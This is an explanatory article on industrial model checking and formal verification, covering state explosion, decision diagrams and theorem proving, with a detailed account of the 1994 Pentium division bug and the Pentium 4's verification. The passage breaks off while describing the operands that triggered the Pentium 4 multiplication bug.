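# Model checking in industry: design bugs that testing had missed

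## How searching a design differs from testing it

Model checking is an automatic method for finding errors in the design of a computer system. An engineer writes a precise model of the system and a property that the system must always have, and a program searches everything the model can do for a case that breaks the property. Model checking is a kind of formal verification, which means showing mathematically that a design meets a written specification. A specification is a precise statement of how a system behaves, what it must do, or both.

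Chip makers and, later, Amazon adopted these methods for much the same reason. Ordinary testing rarely finds design errors that appear only with one pair of numbers in billions, or one ordering of events among millions. According to *Formal Methods at Intel*, an overview by Intel verification specialist Harrison (2010), the 1994 Pentium division bug did a good deal to increase investment in formal verification.

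Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson published the idea of model checking in the United States in 1981, and Queille and Sifakis independently arrived at essentially the same method in France, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recount in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. The alternative at the time was proof by hand. Emerson recalled in Communications of the ACM that papers took 15 pages to prove a half-page program correct.

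### Two clients and one balance

A bank account holds 100. Client A wants to deposit 10 and client B wants to deposit 20. Each client reads the balance in one step, then writes back that number plus its own deposit in a second step. When both have finished, the account should hold 130.

The state of this system is the values of all its variables at one moment: the balance, the copy of the balance that each client may be holding, and how far each client has got. A transition is a step from one state to the next, here a read or a write. An interleaving is one order in which the two clients' steps can take place. Each client must read before it writes, so there are six interleavings.

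| Order of steps | Final balance | Lost deposit |
|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 130 | none |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 130 | none |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 120 | A's |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 120 | A's |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 110 | B's |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 110 | B's |

Four of the six orders lose an update, so the bug is easy to find by listing the orders. Testing can still miss it, because the orders are not equally likely on a real machine. If each client's read and write are a few microseconds apart and the two clients arrive a second apart, nearly every run follows one of the two harmless orders at the top of the table, and a tester can repeat the experiment for hours and see 130 every time.

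The number of possible interleavings grows very quickly as programs get longer or run more processes. Two processes of ten steps each have 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 interleavings. Three such processes have 30!/(10! × 10! × 10!), about 5.6 trillion.

The engineer would naturally check that "if both clients have finished, the balance is 130". A property like this, which must hold in every reachable state, is called an invariant. Invariants are safety properties, meaning they require that nothing bad happens. A finite sequence of steps is enough to refute one, and that sequence is called a counterexample, or error trace. The third row of the table is a counterexample to the invariant about the balance.

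Liveness properties state that something good eventually happens, such as that every client that begins a deposit completes it. No finite run can disprove this, because the client might still finish later. *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a chapter of the TLA+ tutorial, describes the counterexample to a liveness property as a trace that ends in an infinite loop. (TLA+ is Leslie Lamport's mathematical language for describing systems and their required properties.) A design usually needs both safety and liveness properties. An account system in which no client ever writes would lose no updates, but it would also never complete a deposit. An engineer might fix the lost update with a lock that makes B wait while A is working, but B may then wait forever if A crashes while holding the lock.

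### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose each test fails with unknown probability p, independently of the others, and N tests in a row have passed. The chance of this clean run is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 0.05, since any higher failure rate would give a clean run less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/N.

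After a thousand tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000, and after a million it could still be 3 in a million. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Whether that matters depends on how often the system runs in use. If one pair of deposits in a million goes wrong, a million tests would have a 37% chance of finding no failure, and a bank that handles ten million pairs a day would lose about ten updates daily.

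The rule also overstates what the tests show, because it assumes that they are independent and that they sample the orders and inputs of real use in the right proportions. A thousand repetitions on the same quiet machine, with the clients a second apart, are closer to one independent test than to a thousand.

Testing every case is also impractical when errors depend on data rather than concurrency. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years. Harrison (2007), in *Floating-Point Verification*, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs well but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Testing is also not very good at finding bugs that occur in only one in a billion cases.

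### The search, step by step

A model checker visits every state that the model can reach, however improbable. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how TLC, the standard checker for TLA+, works. TLC keeps a queue of states whose successors it has yet to examine and a set of all the states it has seen.

1. TLC generates every initial state, checks it, and puts it in both the queue and the set.
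2. It takes the state at the front of the queue and computes every state that one step can lead to.
3. It looks up each of these next states in the set. If the state is already there, TLC drops it. If the state is new, TLC checks the invariant.
4. If the invariant holds, TLC adds the new state to the end of the queue and to the set, with a pointer to the state it came from.
5. If the invariant fails, TLC follows the pointers back to an initial state and prints the whole path in forward order.
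6. Otherwise it returns to step 2, until the queue is empty.

TLC also reports a deadlock when it finds a state with no possible next step. An engineer would turn that check off for the bank account, because the two clients have nothing left to do once they finish.

The search for the two clients is short enough to run by hand. If each client discards its copy after writing, the model has 13 reachable states. From the initial state, the search finds two states, one in which A has read and one in which B has read. It reaches the state in which both hold a copy of 100 from the first of these, then reaches it again from the second and drops the duplicate. In the twelfth state it generates, both clients have finished and the balance is 120. The pointers then give the trace: A reads 100, B reads 100, A writes 110, B writes 120.

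The search saves work by dropping duplicate states, so it explores each distinct state only once, however many routes lead to it. A ten-step process can be at 11 positions (before the first step, or after any of the ten). Two such processes therefore have 121 combinations of positions, but their steps can be interleaved in 184,756 ways. With three processes, there are 1,331 combinations and 5.6 trillion interleavings. Data add more states, since different orders can leave different values, but there are usually still far fewer states than interleavings.

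Because of the queue's order, TLC examines all the states one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. The first path it finds to a bad state is therefore also a shortest one, though Yu and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed when several worker threads run at once. A shortest path shows an engineer how the design fails without unnecessary steps. Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use model checking for this feature alone.

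TLC has a small chance of missing a reachable state. To save memory, it stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state it has seen instead of the state itself. If two states shared a fingerprint, TLC would wrongly skip the second. The largest model that Yu and colleagues had checked by 1999 had over 60 million reachable states. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any collision among that many states is about one in 10,000.

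### State explosion and the answers to it

Sixty million states is a small number for a model checker, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the design. If each of n processes can be in m states, the whole system may have mⁿ, so ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion. Data can add states just as quickly, since an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. Clarke and colleagues call this growth, known as state explosion, the major problem in model checking, and they add that, on standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. The methods described below work because real designs are seldom the worst case.

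The simplest way to keep the search finite is to check a small configuration. A TLA+ specification may allow any number of processors and message queues of any length, and TLC would never finish checking it. The engineer therefore picks a finite instance, such as three processors with at most three messages in each queue, the example that Yu and colleagues give. This works surprisingly well. For a specification of the Alpha processor's memory rules, the largest instance TLC could check completely in reasonable time had only two processors that issued at most one request each, but checking it still revealed an error.

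Finding no errors with three processors does not, in general, show that there are none with four. Sometimes a separate argument shows that checking a small model is enough. Wing and Vaziri-Farahani (1995), in *Model Checking Software Systems*, checked three protocols that keep clients' local copies of files consistent with a server. The property they checked had to hold for every client, server and file. They argued from the form of the property that a model with at most two clients, one server and one file was enough. At that size, the most complicated protocol had about 43,600 reachable states, and the checker covered them in under a second.

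The same work relied heavily on abstraction, which means leaving out of the model whatever the property being checked does not depend on. Wing and Vaziri-Farahani dropped the contents of the files and kept only whether each side treated a file as valid, invalid, or unknown. They modeled a crashed machine and a broken network link as the same kind of failure. The resulting model of the simplest protocol had 26 states.

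They also gave the checker a property they knew was too strong: whenever the server took the client's copy to be valid, the client did too. In the three-state counterexample, the client asks for the file, the server sends it, and the file is still on its way. This behavior is not a fault in the protocol. A counterexample proves that the model violates the property, but someone still has to work out which of the two is wrong.

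Abstraction can also produce false alarms. In the bank example, an engineer might leave out the amounts and keep one flag per client, raised whenever the other client writes, to mark the client's copy as out of date. The property becomes "no client writes from an out-of-date copy", and the model stays tiny whatever sum the account holds. But if A's deposit happens to be zero, A's write raises B's flag without changing the balance, and the checker reports a lost update in a run that lost nothing. Clarke and colleagues explain that if the abstract model keeps every transition of the original, a property that holds on all paths of the abstract model also holds on the original. A counterexample in the abstract model may have no counterpart in the original, so the checker must replay it there. If the replay fails, the tool uses the failure to restore some of the missing detail and tries again.

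The remaining answer is to stop listing states one at a time. With 100 bits of memory, the set of states in which the first bit is 1 has about 6 × 10²⁹ members, yet a single test describes it. A binary decision diagram generalises this. It begins as a decision tree: test the first variable, branch on 0 or 1, test the next, and carry on down to a leaf marked 0 or 1. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, gives three rules for shrinking the tree:

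- merge leaves that have the same label;
- merge nodes that test the same variable and lead to the same places;
- delete any test whose two branches lead to the same place.

Once no rule applies, each function has only one diagram for a given order of the variables, so two circuits compute the same function exactly when their diagrams for that order match.

For model checking, one diagram represents a set of states and another represents the possible transitions. The checker combines them to find all the set's successors at once, adds these to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, tried this on simple processor pipelines. The version with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. A version with 8-bit registers needed a diagram of 42,000 nodes for its transitions, and the size of this diagram grew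 only in proportion to register width. Verifying the 8-bit version took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

State counts like these are impressive but a little misleading, because the size of the diagram depends on how regular the set of states is and on the order of the variables. Bryant's example is a function that is true when a₁ and b₁ are both 1, or a₂ and b₂ are both 1, and so on up to n pairs. If the diagram tests each a next to its own b, it needs 2n nodes. If it tests all the a's first, it must keep every combination of their values separate until it reaches the b's, so it needs 2(2ⁿ − 1) nodes. With 32 pairs, the first order needs 64 nodes and the second about 8.6 billion. Addition has a small diagram under a good order. For the middle bits of a multiplication, every order gives a diagram of exponential size, which was a problem for checking arithmetic chips this way.

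Partly for such reasons, engineers also use bounded model checking. The tool writes out k steps of the system as a single logical formula and passes it to a general-purpose solver. The formula has a solution exactly when a counterexample of that length exists. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements in which such a tool found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. By 2009 they thought it was probably the most widely used form of model checking for hardware. If the tool finds no counterexample within k steps, there may still be a longer one.

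### Symbolic simulation and theorem proving

Much of the work on chips used methods other than model checking. Of these, symbolic simulation is the closest to ordinary testing. The engineer runs a model of the circuit with variables as inputs instead of fixed values. Harrison illustrates it with an AND gate that has seven inputs, whose output should be 1 only when all seven are 1. Testing every combination of inputs takes 128 runs, while symbolic simulation takes one run with the variables a₀ to a₆ and outputs a formula, which can be compared with the right answer.

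A middle way adds a third value, X, for "don't care". A single 0 among six X's forces the output to 0, so seven such runs and one with all 1's cover every possible input. Three Boolean variables can index these eight cases, so that a single run again covers them all. Symbolic trajectory evaluation, which Harrison called the workhorse of Intel's hardware verification, builds on this combination of X's and Boolean variables. Its specifications have the form "if the circuit satisfies P now, it will satisfy Q after n steps". That suits an arithmetic unit, which delivers a result a fixed number of clock cycles after receiving its operands. It is much less suited to a protocol that runs forever, for which a search of all reachable states is the better tool.

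In theorem proving, people supply the main steps of a proof and a computer checks them, without enumerating states. Suppose that a client must now take a lock before it reads, and releases it as it writes. To prove that no update is ever lost, people need a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. "If all have finished, the total is right" is too weak, because it doesn't describe the states in between. A strong enough statement is that the balance equals the opening sum plus the deposits of all the clients that have written, and that only the client with the lock can have a copy of the balance, which must be current. Reading preserves this, because nobody else can have a copy while the lock is free. Writing preserves it, because the client adds its deposit to an up-to-date balance. The proof holds for any number of clients, which no search of a fixed configuration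 can establish.

The hard part is finding the statement, which can run to many pages for real systems. Wing and Vaziri-Farahani wrote in 1995 that program proofs could cover a couple of thousand lines of code and took months or even years of skilled labour. Harrison orders the methods by this trade-off, from narrow and highly automatic to general and laborious.

In practice, engineers combine theorem proving with automatic checking. Harrison describes a divider circuit for which induction proves that certain invariants hold from step to step, and symbolic trajectory evaluation checks the gate-level details. Kaivola and Narasimhan similarly got around the difficulty with multiplication in Intel's Pentium 4 multiplier by combining theorem proving with checks based on decision diagrams.

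All of these methods are limited to checking a model of the system, whereas a test runs the real system. Harrison describes a chain with four links: the actual requirements, the mathematical specification, the mathematical model, and the actual system. Formal verification connects only the middle two. If real clients resend a write after a timeout and the model leaves out resending, the checker will search every state of the model without examining what happens when a write is resent.

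## The 1994 Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes gave the wrong answer when it divided two numbers. The chip used a lookup table at every step of a division, and a few of the table's cells held 0 instead of 2. Only about one random division in nine billion reached one of these cells. Intel found the bug while testing a later chip, and a mathematician found it independently because two of his computers gave different results. The formal work described at the end of this section came later and played no part in finding the bug.

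### Division two bits at a time

In school long division, one chooses a digit of the quotient, subtracts that digit times the divisor, shifts what is left (the partial remainder) by one place, and repeats. Intel's earlier 486 did this in binary and produced one bit of the quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium worked in base 4 and produced two bits per cycle. It used a method called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s.

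Choosing digits in long division is awkward because a guess that is slightly too high makes the remainder negative and has to be taken back. SRT avoids this by allowing negative digits. For example, if the first guess for the tens digit of 58 ÷ 2 is 3, subtracting 60 leaves −2, so the next digit is −1 and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29. In base 4, the allowed digits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying by these digits is easy in hardware, since doubling a binary number only means shifting it.

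In *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, Edelman (1997) gives the rule for one step of the division. If p is the partial remainder, d the divisor and q the chosen digit, the next partial remainder is 4(p − qd), and q must keep this between −8d/3 and 8d/3. The remaining digits can contribute at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so if the remainder ever exceeds 8/3 of the divisor, no choice of later digits can make up the difference. SRT tolerates a choice between two valid digits but never recovers from an invalid one, although Edelman notes a popular misconception that it corrects its own mistakes.

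A digit is valid when it lies within 2/3 of the ratio p/d, so the ranges for neighbouring digits overlap. Dividing 1.3125 by 1.5 shows how this works:

| Step | Partial remainder | Ratio to divisor | Digit | Next partial remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3125 | 0.875 | 1 | 4 × (1.3125 − 1.5) = −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −1 | 4 × (−0.75 + 1.5) = 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 × (3 − 3) = 0 |

The quotient is 1 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 0.875. The digit 0 would also have worked at step 2. The remainder would then have been −3, the next digit −2, and the quotient 1 + 0 − 2/16, which is also 0.875.

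This slack lets the circuit choose digits from rough values. The Pentium took the top seven bits of the partial remainder and the top five bits of the divisor. The divisor's first bit is always 1, so the circuit used only the other eleven bits to look up the digit in a table of 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells. Each column of the table covers a range of divisors 1/16 wide, and each row covers a range of remainders 1/8 high. Remainders beyond the 8/3 limits should never occur, so Intel filled the cells for them with 0.

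The bug also depended on how the chip stored the remainder. Adding long binary numbers is slow because a carry may have to travel from one end to the other. The Pentium therefore kept the partial remainder in carry-save form, as two numbers whose sum is the true value. In decimal, 499 + 222 would become the digits 611 and the postponed carries 110. To look up a quotient digit, the chip cut both numbers down to seven bits and added the results. This sum could point to the row just below the correct one (Shirriff, 2024, *Intel's $475 million error*). Each cell therefore needs a digit that is valid for remainders in both its own row and the row above.

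### A 0 in place of a 2

When the partial remainder is just under its upper limit of 8d/3, the only valid digit is 2. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) works out what happens if the table supplies 0 instead, using a divisor of 18/16 and a partial remainder of 3, which is exactly 8/3 of the divisor.

1. A correct circuit subtracts twice the divisor, 9/4, which leaves 3/4. Multiplying by 4 gives 3 again, and the division carries on.
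2. The faulty circuit subtracts nothing and multiplies 3 by 4, which gives 12.
3. The chip's register holds only values from −8 to just under 8, so 12 wraps round to −4.
4. The lowest legitimate remainder for this divisor is −3. The value −4 therefore also falls in an unused cell, which holds 0, and the circuit again subtracts nothing.
5. Multiplying by 4 gives −16, which wraps round to 0.

The circuit has lost the whole remainder of 3. The quotient comes out as if the dividend had been smaller by 3, with that 3 scaled down according to how many steps the circuit had already done. These exact values just miss the faulty cell, but actual operands that hit it can be arbitrarily close to them. In the other four affected columns, the circuit loses 4 instead of 3.

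Tim Coe, who designed floating-point units at Vitesse Semiconductor, found the best-known failure, 4195835/3145727. The correct answer is 1.33382045, but the Pentium returned 1.33373907. The divisor is 3 × 2²⁰ − 1, so its scaled binary form is 1.0111 followed only by ones, just below 24/16. By the ninth step, the chip has multiplied by 4 eight times and the partial remainder is close to 4. The chip then subtracts nothing, and multiplying by 4 again gives 16, which wraps round to 0. The lost 4 is equivalent to 4/4⁸ in the scaled dividend. The scaling divided the dividend by 2²² to bring it between 1 and 2, so the error in the original dividend is 2²² × 4/4⁸ = 256. Multiplying the Pentium's quotient by the divisor gives 4195579, which is 256 too small.

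### How rarely a division reached the faulty cells

Edelman proved that a Pentium division can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly beneath it. It must have reached that lower cell from the very top of the region for −1 or −2, with the bits below the cut in both carry-save numbers as large as they can be. The divisor's fifth to tenth bits after the binary point must therefore all be ones, as Coe and Tang had proved earlier. If each of a division's 34 steps had instead landed on one of the 2,048 cells at random, the five bad cells would have spoiled about one division in twelve, and Intel could hardly have missed the bug. The wrong answers that did occur were also hard to notice. A division cannot enter a bad cell before the ninth step, so the first eight base-4 digits are always right, and for operands between 1 and 2 the error is never more than about 0.00005.

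Pratt estimates the error rate at one in nine billion divisions for random double-precision operands and one in 40 billion for single precision. But operands in real programs are far from random, and the divisors that can trigger the error lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or any of these multiplied or divided by a power of two. Pratt built a database of numbers by starting with 1 and randomly adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. In 50 million divisions he got 12 errors, or about one in four million. He also tried dividing whole numbers up to 100 after subtracting a millionth from each. About one in 400 of those divisions had a relative error of at least one in a million. For example, the Pentium computed 4.999999/14.999999 as 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329.

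Shirriff calls the bruised numbers contrived, because anyone whose data is already off by a millionth cannot care much about a little more error. That is a fair objection to Pratt's example, but ordinary rounding also produces such numbers, with much smaller errors. In binary floating point, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out a few parts in 10¹⁶ below 3, and the Pentium could turn that discrepancy into a far larger one.

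### Nicely's reciprocals

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. There are about 1.9 billion such pairs below a trillion, so that range alone required nearly four billion divisions. He spread the work over several computers, computed the reciprocals in two different ways, and compared other totals with published values. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) recounts that one total came out wrong in June 1994. He spent the summer looking for the cause and found a real compiler bug, which he blamed for the error for some time.

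On 4 October Nicely noticed that the sums from a Pentium and a 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. By repeatedly halving the range, he traced the difference to 1/824633702441. The divisor is 18,391 less than 3 × 2³⁸, which puts it in the same error-prone group as Coe's. The failure has nothing to do with the number being prime. Nicely then ruled out the compiler, the motherboard and the data bus, and on 22 October he reproduced the error on a third Pentium, on display in an office-supply shop. Intel's support desk had no answer for him after six days, so on 30 October he emailed a dozen people and magazines.

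Intel's engineers had already noticed the problem in May or June while testing a similar division unit for their next processor, and a corrected Pentium was on the way. The company at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy, which infuriated many of the others. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and about a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip on request. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, dated 26 December 1994, Gwennap still expected the original replacement scheme to cost under $10 million. On 17 January 1995 Intel announced a charge of $475 million.

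### 27,000 years or 24 days

Intel and IBM each published an estimate of how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer:

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

(Intel's first two figures actually give about 25,000 years, but nothing turns on this.)

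Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely. IBM Research (1994) instead simulated sums in dollars and cents. Between one in 300 and one in 2,000 of the results could cause an error when used as a divisor, depending on the size of the amounts. IBM took one in 1,000 as typical and estimated that one numerator in 100,000 would trigger the bug with such a divisor, so the bug would affect one division in 100 million.

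This makes IBM's error rate 90 times Intel's. The two companies differed much more on the number of divisions, where IBM's figure was 4,200 times Intel's. IBM assumed that a user's spreadsheet would perform nearly 4,700 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day. Gwennap objected that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions on the same numbers, so it cannot produce new errors unless the data change. To reach IBM's figure, someone would have to use a spreadsheet with 4.2 million different numbers in a day. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from an assumption that is plainly wrong. Gwennap also pointed out that IBM sold a competing processor.

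IBM's error rate is harder to dismiss. Gwennap considered it an extreme upper bound because IBM had ignored how often operands are whole numbers, but Pratt's database produced errors 25 times more often than IBM's rate. It is unknown how closely either experiment resembles real work, and Edelman doubted that anyone could evaluate the risk properly. Even at Intel's rate, an engineering program that performs 100 million divisions a day would produce an error about every three months.

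Nicely agreed with Intel about the risk to ordinary users. Roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without reporting the bug. Two machines at his workplace kept their faulty chips, and in five years nobody there claimed a reward for showing an uncontrived error on them. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) also reports no "natural occurrence" in the large battery of tests that the company runs on every version of Mathematica. This is good evidence that the bug did little harm, but weaker evidence that it rarely occurred, because a wrong quotient came with no warning and usually had the right leading digits.

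### Why testing did not catch it

By the 3/N rule, testers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of exposing the bug. Pratt estimates that a Pentium could perform nine billion divisions in 75 minutes, so 27 billion would take under four hours on a finished chip, plus whatever time a trustworthy second computer needed to check the answers. Before manufacture, engineers have only simulations of the circuit. At a thousand simulated divisions a second, the same test would take over ten months.

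Choosing operands well would have greatly reduced the number of tests needed. Coe estimated that division by numbers such as 2.9999995 fails about once in 200,000 cases, so by the 3/N rule only 600,000 tests would be needed. After the bug became public, William Kahan wrote a test program that concentrates on operands near the boundaries between the table's regions, which Edelman calls "always a good place to look for difficulties".

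But a tester has to suspect those boundaries first. Pratt observes that engineers usually try to make their tests exercise every part of a design. Anyone who believes that no input can reach a table cell will not write a test for it. If the belief is wrong, these tests will miss the error, while random tests have some chance of reaching the cell.

The Pentium had a built-in test of this table. To catch manufacturing defects, a small circuit ran through all the addresses and computed a checksum of the contents. Shirriff points out that this test could not detect the division bug, because the table held what its designers had intended.

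Pratt's other lesson is that checking a proof by hand can do more harm than good, because people who have convinced themselves on paper that an algorithm works see little reason to have a computer check the proof. This is plausible, but whether it happened at Intel is uncertain. Robert Colwell, the architect of the later Pentium Pro, wrote that managers had pressed the engineers to shrink the table shortly before release, and that the testers had trusted a faulty proof that the change was safe. Shirriff doubts this because Colwell traces the original table to the 486, which had no such table, and because the Pentium's version still had eight unused rows of logic that anyone trying to save space would have removed.

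### Where the empty cells came from

According to Intel's white paper of November 1994, the engineers had generated the table correctly, but the script that transferred it to the chip's logic left out a few entries. Later accounts commonly put the number at five.

Thirty years later Shirriff photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out which transistors were present, and reconstructed the table. He found 16 missing entries, one in each column. Eleven are harmless because divisions never reach them. Where two digits were valid, Intel's table happened to pick the larger one, which pulls the remainder away from the edge where those entries lie. The carry-save lookup rounds down, which lets a very small fraction of divisions reach the other five.

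All 16 cells lie along the upper limit of 8d/3. The designers had to lower some of the table's boundary lines by 1/8 to allow for the lookup landing one row too low. The top line should have stayed where it was, because a correct division can produce remainders right up to it, but the table on the chip follows the lowered line across every column. A copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly one cell from each column along a line with a mathematical meaning. Pratt had already suspected this mistake without seeing the transistors.

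The mistake was apparently easy to make. Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, notes that a table by Goldberg in a computer-architecture textbook contains the same basic error. Shirriff suspects that Intel's explanation was technically true but misleading, and that the "script" was the program that originally calculated the table. His evidence makes a mathematical mistake much more likely to be the cause, though it cannot show who made it or how.

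Intel's repair was better than the newspapers reported. It put a 2 in every unused cell of the table instead of filling in just five cells. This removed the jagged upper and lower edges, so the logic shrank from 112 rows to 74, and the table's correctness no longer depended on knowing exactly where the reachable cells stopped.

### Checks made after the fact

Bryant, whose decision diagrams had made it possible to handle very large sets of states, set out to show that Intel could have found the error with existing tools. He could not check the whole divider, because the diagrams for division, like those for multiplication, grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. He therefore checked a single step, for every divisor d and every pair of carry-save numbers representing the remainder p. If p is at most 8/3 of d in magnitude before the step, the new remainder must equal 4(p − qd), where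 q is the quotient digit, and must stay within the same limit. The first remainder is always within the limit, so if the step meets this condition, the limit is an invariant of the whole division.

The check covers every remainder within the limits, whether or not an actual division produces it, so it catches errors even in cells wrongly believed to be unreachable. Intel had disclosed little about its circuit, so Bryant built a version from Coe's model, with about 1,100 logic gates and 70-bit words. He expressed the condition as a second circuit of about 4,300 gates. The verification succeeded with a correct table and failed when he changed the five entries from 2 to 0. It took about ten minutes on a workstation and used 4.2 million diagram nodes.

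He then removed the table and had the program work out which digits each cell could hold, which took about 12.5 minutes. The only permissible digit for the five faulty cells was 2. The same was true of the eleven harmless cells that Shirriff later found empty.

Bryant estimated that such an analysis would take one person about a month and cost no more than $20,000. Comparing that with $475 million somewhat overstates the method's advantage because, as he says, it is easy to find an error when one knows where it is. He also left out rounding and exponents, and he had no reliable way of verifying the second circuit, which was about four times the size of the one it checked. But the condition is the standard requirement for SRT division, and anyone could have written it down before the bug was discovered. An engineer who had run this check on the Pentium's table in 1992 would very probably have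 found the missing entries.

Other researchers used theorem proving. In *Verifying the SRT division algorithm using theorem proving techniques*, Clarke, German and Zhao (1996) described a circuit similar to the Pentium's as algebraic relations between real numbers. Their prover, Analytica, produced the proofs without human guidance, which was unusual for theorem proving at the time.

In *Modular Verification of SRT Division*, Ruess, Shankar and Srivas used the prover PVS to prove the theory of SRT division for any base and then verify a particular base-4 circuit, including its lookup table. When an engineer leaves a table cell blank, PVS automatically generates an obligation to prove that no division can reach it. This addresses the trap that Pratt described, because engineers can no longer assume without proof that a cell is unreachable.

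Paul Miner of NASA and James Leathrum extended this work in *Verification of IEEE Compliant Subtractive Division Algorithms*. They connected a general class of division algorithms to the rounding rules of the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, but did not cover exceptional cases. They also designed two new lookup tables by modifying an existing one and using PVS to find the entries that no longer worked. PVS detected omissions in the process, and each table took less than three hours to design and verify. This tested PVS more fairly than reproducing the Pentium's error would have, because nobody knew beforehand which entries would be wrong.

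## Arithmetic verification at Intel, AMD and IBM after 1994

Intel first made a concerted attempt to formally verify floating-point arithmetic on the Pentium Pro, the Pentium's successor. A research team set out to cover all of the chip's floating-point circuits, using symbolic trajectory evaluation and a model checker that handled whole words of data instead of single bits. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes this as a one-off project that showed such verification was feasible on an industrial design. Intel later reran the proofs on chips derived from the Pentium Pro, but did not make formal verification part of developing a new product until the Pentium 4.

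The 1994 division bug was only part of the reason for this work. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, write that arithmetic has been a focus of formal verification at Intel ever since the bug, but this is better evidence of when the work began than of why. Bentley (2001), in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, reports that Intel chose the floating-point units and the instruction decoder for formal verification because bugs in both had previously reached released chips, and that it judged the tools were by then good enough to use during design instead of afterwards.

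Designs were also getting much harder to test. *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (Schubert, 2003) reports that engineers found 800 logic bugs in the Pentium before manufacture, 2,240 in the Pentium Pro and 7,855 in the Pentium 4. IBM had no public failure like the Pentium's, but it began experimenting with formal verification on its POWER3 processor in 1996. The division bug probably explains why Intel started with arithmetic and why its managers were willing to pay for proofs, but it explains much less about why chip makers took up formal verification at all.

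### The Pentium 4

The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors. Its register-transfer description, which states what each register receives on every clock cycle, ran to more than a million lines of code. Intel sent the design for manufacture, a step known as tapeout, in December 1999. By then its engineers had filed 7,855 logic bugs:

| How Intel found the bugs | Number |
|---|---|
| Simulating one part of the chip at a time | 3,411 |
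| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 |
| Reading the code | 1,554 |
| Formal verification, equivalence checks and minor categories | 492 |

Formal verification found just over 100 of the bugs in the last row, a little more than 1% of the total. Reading the code found about fifteen times as many. According to Schubert, the testers were meant to catch most of the bugs quickly, and the formal team's main job was to follow them and prove that no bugs remained in the riskiest parts. By tapeout the team had over 10,000 proofs, which it had to keep up to date as the design changed.

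Bentley rates about 20 of these bugs as "high quality", meaning that Intel did not believe any of its other checks before manufacture would have found them. Schubert counts 18 and says that experts on the project classified them. The classification is a judgement, because nobody repeated the project without the proofs, and tests of the finished chip might still have found some of the bugs. Some were outside arithmetic. The instruction decoder computed the wrong length for an illegal instruction at one alignment, and the trace cache could drop valid data and hang the processor. The proofs also uncovered a deadlock that took 21 clock cycles to develop and involved logic by several designers, none of whom could easily have foreseen it.

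The experts' judgement is easier to believe given how little simulation Intel could do. On Pentium III computers, a simulation of the whole chip ran at three to five clock cycles per second. Intel kept several thousand computers busy around the clock and accumulated 2.384 × 10¹¹ simulated cycles of all kinds in three years of work. A 1 GHz processor runs that many cycles in about four minutes. (Bentley says two minutes, which would be right for a 2 GHz processor.)

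### A stray 1 in the product

Two of the bugs were in basic arithmetic. In the floating-point addition instruction, FADD, a 72-bit adder wrongly produced a carry out of its top bit, but only for a specific combination of operands.

The bug in the multiplication instruction, FMUL, involved rounding. The product of two 68-bit numbers can be 136 bits long, and the chip has to discard about half of those bits. To round correctly, it must record whether any of the low-order discarded bits was a 1, which it does in a single "sticky" bit. In "round up" mode, a 1 anywhere in the discarded part means that the chip must move up to the next number it can represent.

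For example, the product of 3,000,001 and 2,000,001 is 6,000,005,000,001. A machine that keeps seven decimal digits would keep 6000005 and discard 000001. Since the discarded part isn't zero, rounding up gives 6000006. If the machine fails to detect the final 1, it treats the product as exact and incorrectly returns 6000005.

The operands that triggered the Pentium 4 bug have the same shape in binary:

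- first operand = X × 2^(i+15) + 2^i
- second operand = Y × 2^(j+15) + 2^j

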